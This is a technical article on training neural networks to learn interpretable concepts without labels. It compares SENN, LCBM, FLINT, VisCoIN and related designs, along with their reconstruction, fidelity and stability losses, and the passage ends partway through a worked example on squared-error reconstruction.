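# Learning interpretable concepts without concept labels, using reconstruction and fidelity losses

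## Concepts, autoencoders and the combined loss

Concept-based explanation aims to make neural networks understandable. It describes a network's prediction in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can recognise in the input, such as wheels in a picture of a vehicle, instead of single pixels or internal weights. In many systems, people choose the concepts beforehand and label by hand the images that show them. Other methods use no such labels and learn the concepts during training under a set of penalties. The concept values must hold enough information to rebuild the input, lead to the same answer as the network gives, and be few and distinct. Concepts that meet all these requirements can still mean nothing to a person, and the network may not use them to reach its answer.

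### A bird classifier and an autoencoder

Bird photographs are the standard test for this kind of work. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 of them, covering 200 species. A classifier for these photographs takes the pixels of one picture and returns a probability for each species. Its earlier layers turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, called the photograph's hidden representation, and its last layer turns that list into the 200 probabilities. The hidden representation holds whatever helped to separate the species during training, but its numbers have no names, and a birdwatcher could not interpret them.

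Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species. A crow adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives "crow" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "crow" a probability of 0.1. Researchers can also train a network for several aims at once by minimizing a weighted sum of losses.

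An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that code. The training loss is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and its reconstruction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 40 numbers this way. Training requires no labels because each image serves as its own target.

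When concepts are learned without labels, each number in that short code also serves as the value of one concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number from 0 to 1. For the concept "striped wing", 0 means that the stripes are absent, 1 means that they are present, and values in between allow for degrees. Some systems drop the upper limit. The part of the network that computes these values is called the concept encoder.

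### Explaining a finished network, or training one to explain itself

One way to obtain concepts is to search for them in the hidden representation of a trained network. Such post-hoc methods don't change the network, so they can't reduce its accuracy, but the explanation comes from a separate modelling process with its own assumptions. Li and colleagues argue that it may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one classification, none of them the real reason. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) showed a related weakness in post-hoc methods that score single pixels. Adding faint noise to an image of a digit changed the network's probability for its answer by no more than 0.0001, but changed the explanations considerably.

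The alternative is to build the explanation into the training, so that the network learns to predict and to describe its input at the same time. Such a network is called self-explaining, or "ante-hoc". This can reduce accuracy, because the extra demands compete with the main task, but the drop can be tiny. Li and colleagues reached 99.22% accuracy on digits with their self-explaining network and 99.23% with an ordinary one. However, digits are easy to classify, and photographs of birds are a harder test.

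### Concept bottleneck models and the price of labels

The best-known self-explaining design learns from human labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the network into two parts, g and f. The first part, g, turns a bird photograph x into 112 concept values for properties such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part, f, computes the species from only those values, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Each training example therefore needs a photograph, a species name and a full set of concept labels.

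Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In the independent version, f learns from the human labels, g learns to predict those labels, and the two are connected only after training. In the sequential version, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's outputs. The joint version trains both at once on the species loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the human labels count. On birds, the joint version misidentified 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the other two versions.

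The user of a concept bottleneck network can change a concept value by hand and see how the prediction changes, which is called a concept intervention. On knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two concept values per image cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. An ordinary network has no concept values to correct. Its hidden representation also matched the human concepts less well. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird concepts out of a trained ordinary network, they got 9% of the values wrong, compared with 3% in the bottleneck network.

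All of this depends on labels, which take a lot of human work to collect. Wah and colleagues had crowdworkers answer 28 questions about every photograph, about 330,000 answers in all, to fill in 312 yes-or-no attributes. Each answer came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then dropped the attributes that remained in fewer than ten species, which left the 112.

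The vote introduced new errors, because males and females of a species can look different and a wing may be out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. They also trained classifiers on those original answers alone, and the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for bottleneck models are commonly above 70%. Part of the difference may be due to leakage, which is information in the concept values that helps the prediction but isn't part of their stated meaning.

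Concept labels can be incomplete even when experts provide them. In the knee data, radiologists recorded most features only for patients who showed definite arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues had to assume that all other patients lacked those features, and they merged the two mildest grades because the concepts did not distinguish between them.

Most image collections have no concept labels. One remedy is to use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to label whether each concept is present. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts Worth Having* that such labels are cheap but less reliable. They got more accurate concepts by having people label as little as 1% of the data and spreading those labels to similar images. Even with perfect labels, the network can learn only the concepts that somebody thought to list,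 as Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) point out in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*.

Learning concepts without labels also has drawbacks. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, rate unlabelled methods as easy to scale but low in trust, because nobody controls what the concepts are and users must interpret them afterwards. Debole and colleagues warn that concepts learned without supervision can fail to match human ones completely. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), methods that avoid annotation also typically use vocabularies larger than any single task or prediction needs, which makes them harder to inspect.

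### The combined loss

If no human labels say what the concepts should be, something else in the training has to shape them. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, used a sum of three losses:

L = L_C + αL_R + βL_F

Take a photograph of a crow. The network computes a hidden representation and, from it, a species. The concept encoder takes the same hidden representation and produces the concept values. These go to a decoder, which tries to rebuild the photograph, and also to a small second classifier, which names a species from the concept values alone. The terms of the sum then penalise different failures:

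- L_C, the classification loss, is high when the network names the wrong species.
- L_R, the reconstruction loss, is high when the decoder cannot rebuild the photograph from the concept values.
- L_F, the fidelity loss, is high when the species predicted from the concept values differs from the network's own answer.
- Many systems add a sparsity term, γL_S, which is high when a single photograph activates many concepts.

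Researchers choose the positive weights α, β and γ. Setting all three to zero would leave an ordinary classifier. In a bottleneck, the network already computes its answer from the concept values, so there is no separate answer to compare and L_F is omitted.

No single loss term is enough. An encoder trained only for reconstruction could use most of its values to represent sky and foliage, which fill much of a bird photograph but help little in identifying the species. If the encoder is trained only to agree with the network, the concept values may become the species scores in a different order, and a concept that means "crow" doesn't explain why the network classified a bird as a crow. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) designed some of the penalties in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* to avoid this outcome.

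When human labels are available, Sarkar and colleagues add another term to the loss that measures the distance between the concept values and the labels. Without that term, no part of the loss depends on whether a person would recognise the concepts. It is a hypothesis that good reconstruction leads to understandable concepts, and the loss does not guarantee it.

The combined loss developed over several years. Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a classifier together, and added two terms that tie the network's stored examples to real training images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generalised the stored examples to concepts of any kind, kept the reconstruction penalty, and added a penalty that makes similar inputs get similar explanations. Parekh and colleagues left the classifier unrestricted and trained an interpreter next to it, so they needed a loss to make the two agree. Sarkar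 and colleagues simplified the design and applied it to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) also uses a decoder that rebuilds the image from the concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text, but uses labels to define some of the concepts and a reconstruction loss to train an extra component that captures what those concepts miss.

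### What "fidelity" and "faithfulness" mean

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, finds that the literature often uses "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. In work on concept learners, the same word can also refer to quite different measurements.

| Source | Word in the source | What it refers to | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
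| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | fidelity | the concept values preserve the relevant information in the input | low reconstruction error |
| Parekh and colleagues | fidelity to input | a decoder can rebuild the input from the concept values | low reconstruction error |
| Parekh and colleagues | fidelity to output | the interpreter's output is close to the network's | output fidelity |
| Sarkar and colleagues | fidelity | share of inputs on which the prediction from concepts matches the network's | output fidelity |
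| Sinha and colleagues | concept fidelity | inputs of the same class have similar concept values | within-class consistency |
| Sarkar and colleagues | faithfulness | share of inputs for which the concepts alone give the correct label | accuracy from concepts alone |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | faithfulness | the importance scores match the concepts' true importance | faithfulness |

The differences between accuracy, output fidelity and within-class consistency matter when interpreting results. Sarkar and colleagues trained their network without concept labels on an older and smaller set of bird photographs. The network classified 63.05% of them correctly, and the second classifier, which used only the concept values, classified 61.49% correctly. Their predictions matched 97.52% of the time, so the concepts reproduced the network's mistakes as well as its successes. If the network mistakes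 a raven for a crow and the concepts also lead to "crow", output fidelity goes up and accuracy goes down. An encoder that recorded only the species would score perfectly on within-class consistency.

Completeness, as Kůr and colleagues use the term, is how well the best possible predictor could recover the network's outputs from the concept values. Output fidelity is closely related, but it measures how well the system's actual predictor does this, so low output fidelity can result from a poor predictor rather than poor concepts. Sarkar and colleagues call a set of concepts complete when it captures all the information in the image. This is a much stronger requirement, since a classifier may ignore most of what a photograph shows.

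The meaning of "ante-hoc" also varies. Kůr and colleagues use it to mean that the concepts take part in the prediction. Sarkar and colleagues apply it to any network that learns its explanations during training, including their own, which does not compute its predictions from the concepts.

From here on, an explanation is faithful if the network's answer depends on the concepts in the way the explanation describes. High output fidelity does not establish this, because the network might recognise a seabird by the water behind it while the concept values give the same species based on the beak. Faithfulness is hard to measure even for simpler explanations that score or select parts of the input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three common tests for these explanations. One checks whether the scores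 predict how the output changes when the input changes, another keeps only the parts that the explanation selects, and the third deletes those parts. The researchers proved that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Any claim that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to specify the test used.

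## Deciding whether predictions pass through the concepts

The architecture of a self-explaining network partly determines, before training starts, whether its explanations will be faithful. In some designs, such as concept bottleneck models, the later layers receive only the concept values. If those values leave out the black plumage in a photograph of a crow, the network cannot use the plumage in its prediction. In other designs, the network predicts from its full hidden representation, as an ordinary classifier does, and the concept encoder is a side branch. This design gives the network more flexibility, but it may recognise the crow by a feature that no concept records.

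When predictions pass through the concepts, the classifier is limited because a few dozen numbers must carry all the information it needs. Some designers ease this limit by letting each concept's weight vary from image to image. The classifier then receives more information about the image, but some of it can reach the prediction through the weights instead of the concept values.

### SENN, a linear model with changing weights

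Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built their self-explaining neural network (SENN) by starting from linear regression and relaxing it in steps. Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

People can follow a linear model because its inputs are measured quantities, each weight shows how much its input raises or lowers the output, and the contributions add up. But a linear model is too simple for photographs, because no fixed weight for the pixel in the top left corner would help to identify a crow.

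They therefore let the weights depend on the input. A neural network reads x and outputs the weights θ(x), which gives f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where ᵀ means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that this model, without further constraints, is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. They then replace the pixels with the values of k concepts, which come from a concept encoder h:

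f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

For classification, the weight network outputs a separate set of weights for each class. Suppose a SENN has three concepts and must decide whether a photograph shows a crow or a cormorant. The numbers below are invented.

| Concept | Value | Weight for "crow" | Contribution | Weight for "cormorant" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black plumage | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
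| stout beak | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | −1.0 | −0.70 |
| webbed feet | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Score | | | 2.55 | | 0.60 |

The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, which gives "crow" a probability of 88%. The explanation consists of the concept values and their weights for the winning class, so a user can see that the plumage and the beak raised the score for "crow" and that the faint sign of webbed feet lowered it slightly. A user can also remove a concept by setting its weights to zero. Without the plumage, the scores are 0.75 and −0.30, and the probability of "crow" falls to 74%.

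SENN is not a strict concept bottleneck, because its weight network takes the image itself as input. Two images with identical concept values can get different weights and therefore different predictions.

### The five conditions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow ways of combining the contributions other than a plain sum. In their definition, a self-explaining model has the form f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)) and meets five conditions:

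1. The function g is monotone and additively separable, so the effect of one contribution does not depend on the others.
2. Raising a contribution never lowers the output. In symbols, ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0, where zᵢ = θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x).
3. The weights are stable relative to the concepts. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, for which ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of the input.
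5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum meets the two conditions on g automatically. The designer chooses k, and what counts as interpretable depends on the application. For learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely on a decoder, a sparsity term and example images. They derive a new loss term for only one condition, the stability of the weights.

### The stability penalty

Imagine that the weights stay constant in the neighbourhood of a photograph. A small change to the pixels can then alter the score only by altering the concept values. The chain rule of calculus gives the size of the effect as θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x), where J_h, the Jacobian of h, lists how strongly each concept value responds to each pixel. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare this with the real response of the score, its gradient ∇f(x), and penalise the difference:

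L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

The full training loss is L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h, where L_y is the classification loss, L_h is the reconstruction loss, and λ and ξ are the weights on L_θ and L_h.

The product rule shows what the penalty measures when g is a plain sum. The gradient of the score has two parts, one from changes in the concepts and one from changes in the weights:

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

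The first part equals θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x). Subtracting it from the full response and taking the norm gives L_θ = ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖, the size of the part that comes from changes in the weights. In the crow example, suppose slightly darkening the bird raises "black plumage" by 0.05 and doesn't change the other concepts. With a weight of 2.0, the score for "crow" should rise by 0.10. If it rises by 0.25, changes in the weights caused the other 0.15, and the explanation poorly predicted the network's response.

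The penalty matters most in the degenerate case where the concept encoder outputs 1, 1, 1 for every photograph. The weight network can then produce exactly the same scores as before by outputting 2.55, 0 and 0 for "crow" and 0.60, 0 and 0 for "cormorant". The equation f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) still holds and accuracy is unchanged, but the weight network has become an ordinary classifier and a user learns nothing from the concepts.

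When h is constant, its Jacobian is zero, and the penalty becomes ‖∇f(x)‖, which measures the score's full sensitivity to the image. Training could bring this to zero only by making the scores insensitive to small changes in the pixels, which conflicts with telling images apart. The formal condition is stricter. Constant concepts make the right-hand side of the inequality zero, so the weights cannot change within any neighbourhood. If the possible inputs form one connected region, the network must then give every image the same output.

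The penalty discourages the degenerate case but doesn't rule it out. Training computes the penalty only at the training images, so a network could keep its scores flat around each one and let them change in between. Changes in the weights can also cancel out. If two concepts both have the value 0.5, and one weight rises by as much as the other falls, the score and the penalty stay the same but the explanation changes. The reconstruction loss also gives some protection, because no decoder can rebuild different photographs from identical concept values.

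Weaker versions of the problem are harder to rule out, because SENN is designed to have most of its capacity in the weights. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a concept encoder with two convolutional layers and a weight network with five. Parekh and colleagues found evidence that such weights can determine much of the prediction. When they shuffled the concept values within each image, SENN's accuracy on a set of sketches fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

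The penalty itself lowers accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, SENN scored 99.11% without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. On some small tabular datasets it even raised accuracy, probably because it regularized the whole model. It also made the explanations more stable. In one test on records from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk of reoffending, training with the penalty led SENN to give more consistent explanations for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American.

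Longer training time is a bigger drawback. The loss contains a gradient, so each training step must compute that gradient and then differentiate through it. When Parekh and colleagues trained SENN and their system for the same number of passes over CIFAR-10 on the same type of graphics processor, SENN took 10,210 seconds and their system took 1,548.

### LCBM, with concepts that are on or off

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) presents the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), a later design in which predictions pass through the concepts. The design is based on the premise that a single number per concept holds too little information when there are few concepts, so LCBM gives each concept both an on-off value and an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that can record details. For the concept "vehicle", the embedding might hold the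 vehicle's colour and size.

The network processes a photograph as follows:

1. A pretrained image network, which stays frozen during training, turns the photograph into a hidden representation.
2. For each concept j, a small network turns this representation into the embedding cⱼ.
3. LCBM multiplies the embedding by a learned reference point, the prototype tⱼ, and squeezes the result into a probability, πⱼ = σ(cⱼ · tⱼ). The closer the embedding lies to the direction of the prototype, the higher the probability.
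4. It draws the concept value ĉⱼ, which is 1 with probability πⱼ and otherwise 0.
5. For each class i, another small network reads the embedding and outputs a weight, wᵢⱼ = φᵢ(cⱼ). The score of the class is Σⱼ wᵢⱼĉⱼ, and the highest score wins.

A concept contributes its weight to each class when it is on and zero when it is off. The weight depends on the concept's embedding, so it can differ between images. The explanation is therefore linear for any one image, as in SENN, but no single set of weights describes the whole network. When a user switches a concept on by hand, the concept also needs an embedding, and LCBM uses the prototype.

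The embeddings can carry far more information than the on-off values. Thirty on-off values amount to 30 bits, while their 30 embeddings contain 3,840 numbers. In the paper's test, accuracy rose with embedding size on both datasets before levelling off, so the predictions evidently draw on more than which concepts are on. The extra information may be legitimate detail about the concepts or leakage. LCBM also has no counterpart to SENN's stability penalty, so its weights are free to change quickly between similar images.

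The method is much more accurate than SENN. The paper compares both methods with an ordinary network trained end to end, using ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, as the base. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 200 and 100 classes, respectively, and the bird dataset covers the usual 200 species.

| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | LCBM | SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
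| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.50% | 81.33% | 75.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 59.51% | 57.92% | 43.46% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 57.61% | 57.79% | 38.17% |
| Birds | 112 | 67.96% | 60.52% | 44.84% |

According to the paper's text, LCBM scores at most 1–2% below the ordinary network, but the paper's figures for birds show a gap of more than seven points. With a vision transformer, a stronger image network, as the base, LCBM reached 78.05% on birds, compared with 78.65% for the ordinary network. The frozen ResNet-18 may therefore have limited LCBM's performance more than the concepts did.

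### A thin side branch

Sarkar and colleagues left the network's prediction path unchanged and added only small components beside it. Their main network is also a ResNet18. Its hidden representation goes to the usual final layer, which predicts the class, and to a concept encoder, which is a single fully connected layer (each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs). They used 10 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. The second classifier, which predicts the class from the concept values, is also a single layer.

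Sarkar and colleagues discard the decoder after training and keep the main network and the small explanation module, so producing an explanation adds little to prediction time. The whole system took about 60% of the memory and training time of SENN, mainly because it has no large weight network. It took about 1.5 times the memory and training time of a concept bottleneck model, which needs no decoder because people have labelled its concepts.

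Training the concept branch also affects the prediction, because gradients from the reconstruction and fidelity losses pass back through the concept encoder into the shared layers. These gradients push the hidden representation towards something that the concepts can describe. But the final layer can still use any part of that representation, including parts that the concept encoder ignores.

Sarkar and colleagues report 91.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.50% for SENN, and 65.09% on ImageNet, compared with 58.55%. But these figures are for their main network, whose predictions bypass the concepts, while SENN's predictions use its concepts. It is fairer to compare SENN with their second classifier, whose only input is the concept values. That classifier scored 90.86% on CIFAR-10, still well ahead of SENN, and 59.73% on ImageNet, which reduces the lead there from 6.5 percentage points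 to 1.2. Another table in the same paper gives the ImageNet result as 58.73%, which would reduce the lead to 0.2 points.

The paper's accuracy tables do not include a ResNet18 trained for classification alone, so they do not show how much the extra losses lower the main network's accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues mention only that it did slightly better without the decoder. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 91.5% and 91.7% with 5, 10 or 15 concepts, as one would expect when predictions do not have to pass through the concepts.

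### FLINT, an interpreter that reads hidden layers

Parekh and colleagues made the separation explicit in their Framework to Learn with Interpretation (FLINT). It trains two models together, a predictor f, which can be any deep classifier, and an interpreter, which explains it. The interpreter takes the outputs of chosen hidden layers of the predictor, passes them through a shallow network of about three layers to get the concept values Φ(x), none of them negative, and predicts the class with one set of weights W:

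interpreter's output = softmax(WᵀΦ(x))

Unlike the weights in SENN and LCBM, W is the same for every image, so it can help explain a whole class as well as a single prediction. For one image, the relevance of a concept is its contribution to the winning class divided by the largest absolute contribution of any concept. If the contributions for the crow are again 1.80, 1.05 and −0.30, the relevances are 1.00, 0.58 and −0.17. With a threshold of 0.2, the explanation would list the plumage and the beak. Averaging the relevances over all images that the network classifies as crows shows which concepts matter for crows in general.

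The choice of hidden layers affects what the interpreter can learn. Layers near the output already contain most of the decision. When Parekh and colleagues connected the interpreter to the last block of a ResNet18, only one concept became active per image, and each concept belonged to a single class. They had better results with the two blocks before the last one.

The accuracy comparison covers four datasets: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, and sketches of animals and fruit (QuickDraw). The ordinary network in the table has the same architecture as FLINT's predictor but was trained without the interpreter.

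| Dataset | Ordinary network | FLINT's predictor | FLINT's interpreter | SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 77.8% |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 85.5% |

Training with an interpreter barely reduced the predictor's accuracy. The same was true in single runs on harder data, where the predictor scored 71.0% on birds and the ordinary network scored 71.3%. With a deep predictor, training took around 10% longer on CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw. The ResNet predictor has 11 million parameters, the interpreter about 530,000 and the decoder 4.9 million. For the digits, where the predictor is a small network, adding the interpreter and decoder doubled the training time.

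SENN's seven-point gap on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence against making predictions pass through concepts than it seems. Parekh and colleagues built SENN on VGG, an older architecture, and FLINT on a ResNet-18, so the gap combines the effects of the design and the base network. SENN's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies widely with the base network, from 75.60% with a ResNet-18 to 91.97% with a vision transformer in the LCBM experiments. On the QuickDraw sketches, SENN matched the ordinary network.

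FLINT's interpreter provides a better test, since it predicts from the concept values alone, with fixed weights. It lost 0.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because the predictor and the interpreter share hidden layers but have different final parts. They note that anyone who puts faithfulness first can drop the final part of the predictor and let the interpreter make the decisions. Predictions then pass through the concepts, and the loss of accuracy is the gap between the interpreter's score and the ordinary network's.

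### Adding concepts to a frozen classifier

Both kinds of layout can also use an already trained classifier. In the post-hoc version of FLINT, the classifier stays frozen, and training adjusts only the interpreter and the decoder. This suits an organisation that has already tested and approved its classifier, but the hidden layers can't adapt to the concepts. On CIFAR-10, the interpreter's prediction matched the frozen classifier's on 89.1% of images, compared with 93.2% after joint training.

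*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisCoIN, a system that combines a trained classifier with a trained image generator, which produces realistic pictures from a list of numbers. Both networks stay frozen while training adjusts three smaller parts between them. A concept encoder computes concept values from the classifier's hidden layers. A single layer, with the same weights for every image, predicts the class from those values. A "concept translator" converts the values into input for the generator, which replaces the usual decoder.

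VisCoIN can be seen as either kind of layout. As an explanation of the frozen classifier, it is a side branch, with no guarantee that the classifier reaches its predictions in the same way. But VisCoIN's own predictions come only from the concepts, and they were nearly as accurate as the classifier's. With 256 concepts, it identified 79.44% of birds correctly, against 80.56% for the frozen classifier, a ResNet50. On photographs of 196 car models, it scored 79.89% against 82.28%. FLINT's interpreter, on the same frozen classifiers, reached 77.2% on birds and 75.95% on cars. The method of Sarkar and colleagues reached only 51.76% on birds, but it used a different base network and mostly default settings.

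VisCoIN did not need 256 concepts to be accurate. With 64, it still identified 78.91% of the birds, although reconstruction became worse. This suggests that a model can use fixed weights and predict through its concepts without losing too much accuracy, even for 200 similar species, if a strong classifier supplies the hidden layers.

The generator also adds computing time. A ready-made one was available for faces, but adapting existing generators took the researchers 21 hours for birds and 18.5 hours for cars on one graphics processor. They left SENN out of the comparison because its penalty requires the Jacobian of the concepts with respect to every pixel, which has about 50 million entries for a 256 by 256 colour image and 256 concepts.

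The table below sets out what each layout guarantees and what it costs. "Ordinary" means a comparable network without concepts.

| Design | What the layout guarantees | What it leaves open | Accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | The score is the sum of concept values times weights | The weights read the image directly and may do most of the work | CIFAR-10: 77.8%, ordinary 84.7% (different base networks) | High: a gradient inside the loss and a large weight network |
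| LCBM | A concept that is off contributes nothing | Embeddings can carry information beyond the concept's meaning | CIFAR-10: 81.3%, ordinary 81.5%; birds: 60.5%, ordinary 68.0% | Small networks for each concept and class, and a decoder, on a frozen base |
| Sarkar and colleagues | The main network can use its full hidden representation | The answer may not depend on the concepts | CIFAR-10: 91.7%, or 90.9% from concepts alone; no ordinary network for comparison | About 60% of SENN's |
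| FLINT, predictor decides | The predictor is unrestricted, and the concepts come from its own hidden layers | The predictor's final part may work differently from the interpreter | CIFAR-10: 84.5%, ordinary 84.7% | About 10% more time than an ordinary ResNet18 |
| FLINT, interpreter decides | The answer comes from concept values and fixed weights | Whether people understand the concepts | CIFAR-10: 84.0%, ordinary 84.7% | Same training as above |
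| Post-hoc FLINT | The existing classifier does not change | Same gap as in FLINT when the predictor decides, and lower agreement on CIFAR-10 | Same as the existing classifier | Interpreter and decoder only |
| VisCoIN | Its own answer comes from concept values and fixed weights | Whether the frozen classifier uses the same concepts | Birds: 79.4%, ordinary 80.6% | Three small parts, plus up to 21 hours for a generator if none exists |

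## Choosing what the concepts must reconstruct

Without labels, what the concept values record depends in large part on the reconstruction loss, and so on what the decoder has to rebuild. Making the prediction pass through those values isn't enough to determine what they record. In SENN, FLINT and the system of Sarkar and colleagues, the decoder rebuilds the pixels of the image. VisCoIN's decoder produces an image that should look like the original, and other methods rebuild the hidden activations of a trained network. The target affects which properties of a bird photograph the concepts can leave out without increasing the loss much.

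### Squared error on pixels

Let Φ(x) be the concept values of an image x, and d the decoder. The reconstruction is x̂ = d(Φ(x)), and the usual loss adds up the squared differences over all n values in the image:

L_R = ‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

Each pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. If the decoder gives a crow white wings, the loss is high, and training adjusts both networks. The encoder learns to produce different concept values for dark and white wings, and the decoder learns to turn those values into the right colour. Sarkar and colleagues use this loss. Parekh and colleagues also use it in FLINT, but note that absolute differences would work too.

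The squared error also has a meaning in information theory. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which applies concept learning to teams of AI agents, treats the decoder's output as the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ². The log-probability of the original image given its concept values c is then

log q(x | c) = −‖x − d(c)‖² / 2σ² + constant

Lowering the squared error raises this log-probability, and therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between the input and the concepts. Mutual information measures how much the concept values reveal about the input. But the bound concerns only the amount of information, so with 3,072 concepts for an image of 3,072 values, the encoder could reach zero error by copying one value into each concept. *Escaping Local Views* mentions bottlenecks and extra penalties as ways to discourage such copying.

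Squared error also favours blurred pictures. Suppose the concept values don't record whether the sky behind a bird is black (0) or white (1), and the training images that share those values are split evenly between the two. A decoder that always outputs grey (0.5) has a squared error of 0.25 per sky pixel. One that always outputs black has an error of 0 on half the images and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. Squared error is always lowest when the decoder outputs the average of the images that fit the concept values, even if no real image looks like that average.

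### Turning prototypes back into images

Li and colleagues used the decoder both to train their network and to display what it had learned. The network classifies a digit by comparing the digit's 40-number code with 15 learned prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers. The decoder turns such codes into images, so it can also turn the prototypes into images.

This works only if the prototypes resemble the codes of real images, because the decoder has not learned what to do with other codes. Li and colleagues therefore added a loss term that pulls each prototype pⱼ towards the nearest encoded training image:

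R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

Here m is the number of prototypes and f is the encoder. Another term, R₂, pulls each encoded image towards its nearest prototype. When Li and colleagues removed R₁ in a test on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images.

The digits were sharp. The average squared error was 4.22 per image, summed over 784 pixels, so a typical pixel was off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cars, which the network had to sort by viewing angle, all had the same "average" colour. Li and colleagues concluded that colour was unimportant to how the network judged the angle. Minimising squared error would also produce an average colour if the codes near a prototype held no information about colour. On pictures of clothing, the decoded prototypes kept the outlines but lost details such as stripes and collars.

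### Ten numbers for 3,072 pixel values

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. Sarkar and colleagues describe it with 10 concepts, each a single number, so the encoder has to discard most of the image. The squared reconstruction error determines which parts the encoder keeps.

If the encoder and decoder are linear, the best solution is principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. With 10 concepts, the reconstruction keeps the variation along the first 10 directions and loses the rest. But the loss doesn't determine the individual concepts. If one encoder outputs a and b, and another outputs a + b and a − b, a linear decoder can rebuild the image equally well from either pair.

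Large areas have an advantage because they contain many values. Suppose the background of a bird picture takes up 2,000 values and the beak 12 (four pixels in three colours), with all values between 0 and 1.

| Mistake | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Every background value is off by 0.1 | 2,000 × 0.1² | 20 |
| Every beak value is off by 1 | 12 × 1² | 12 |

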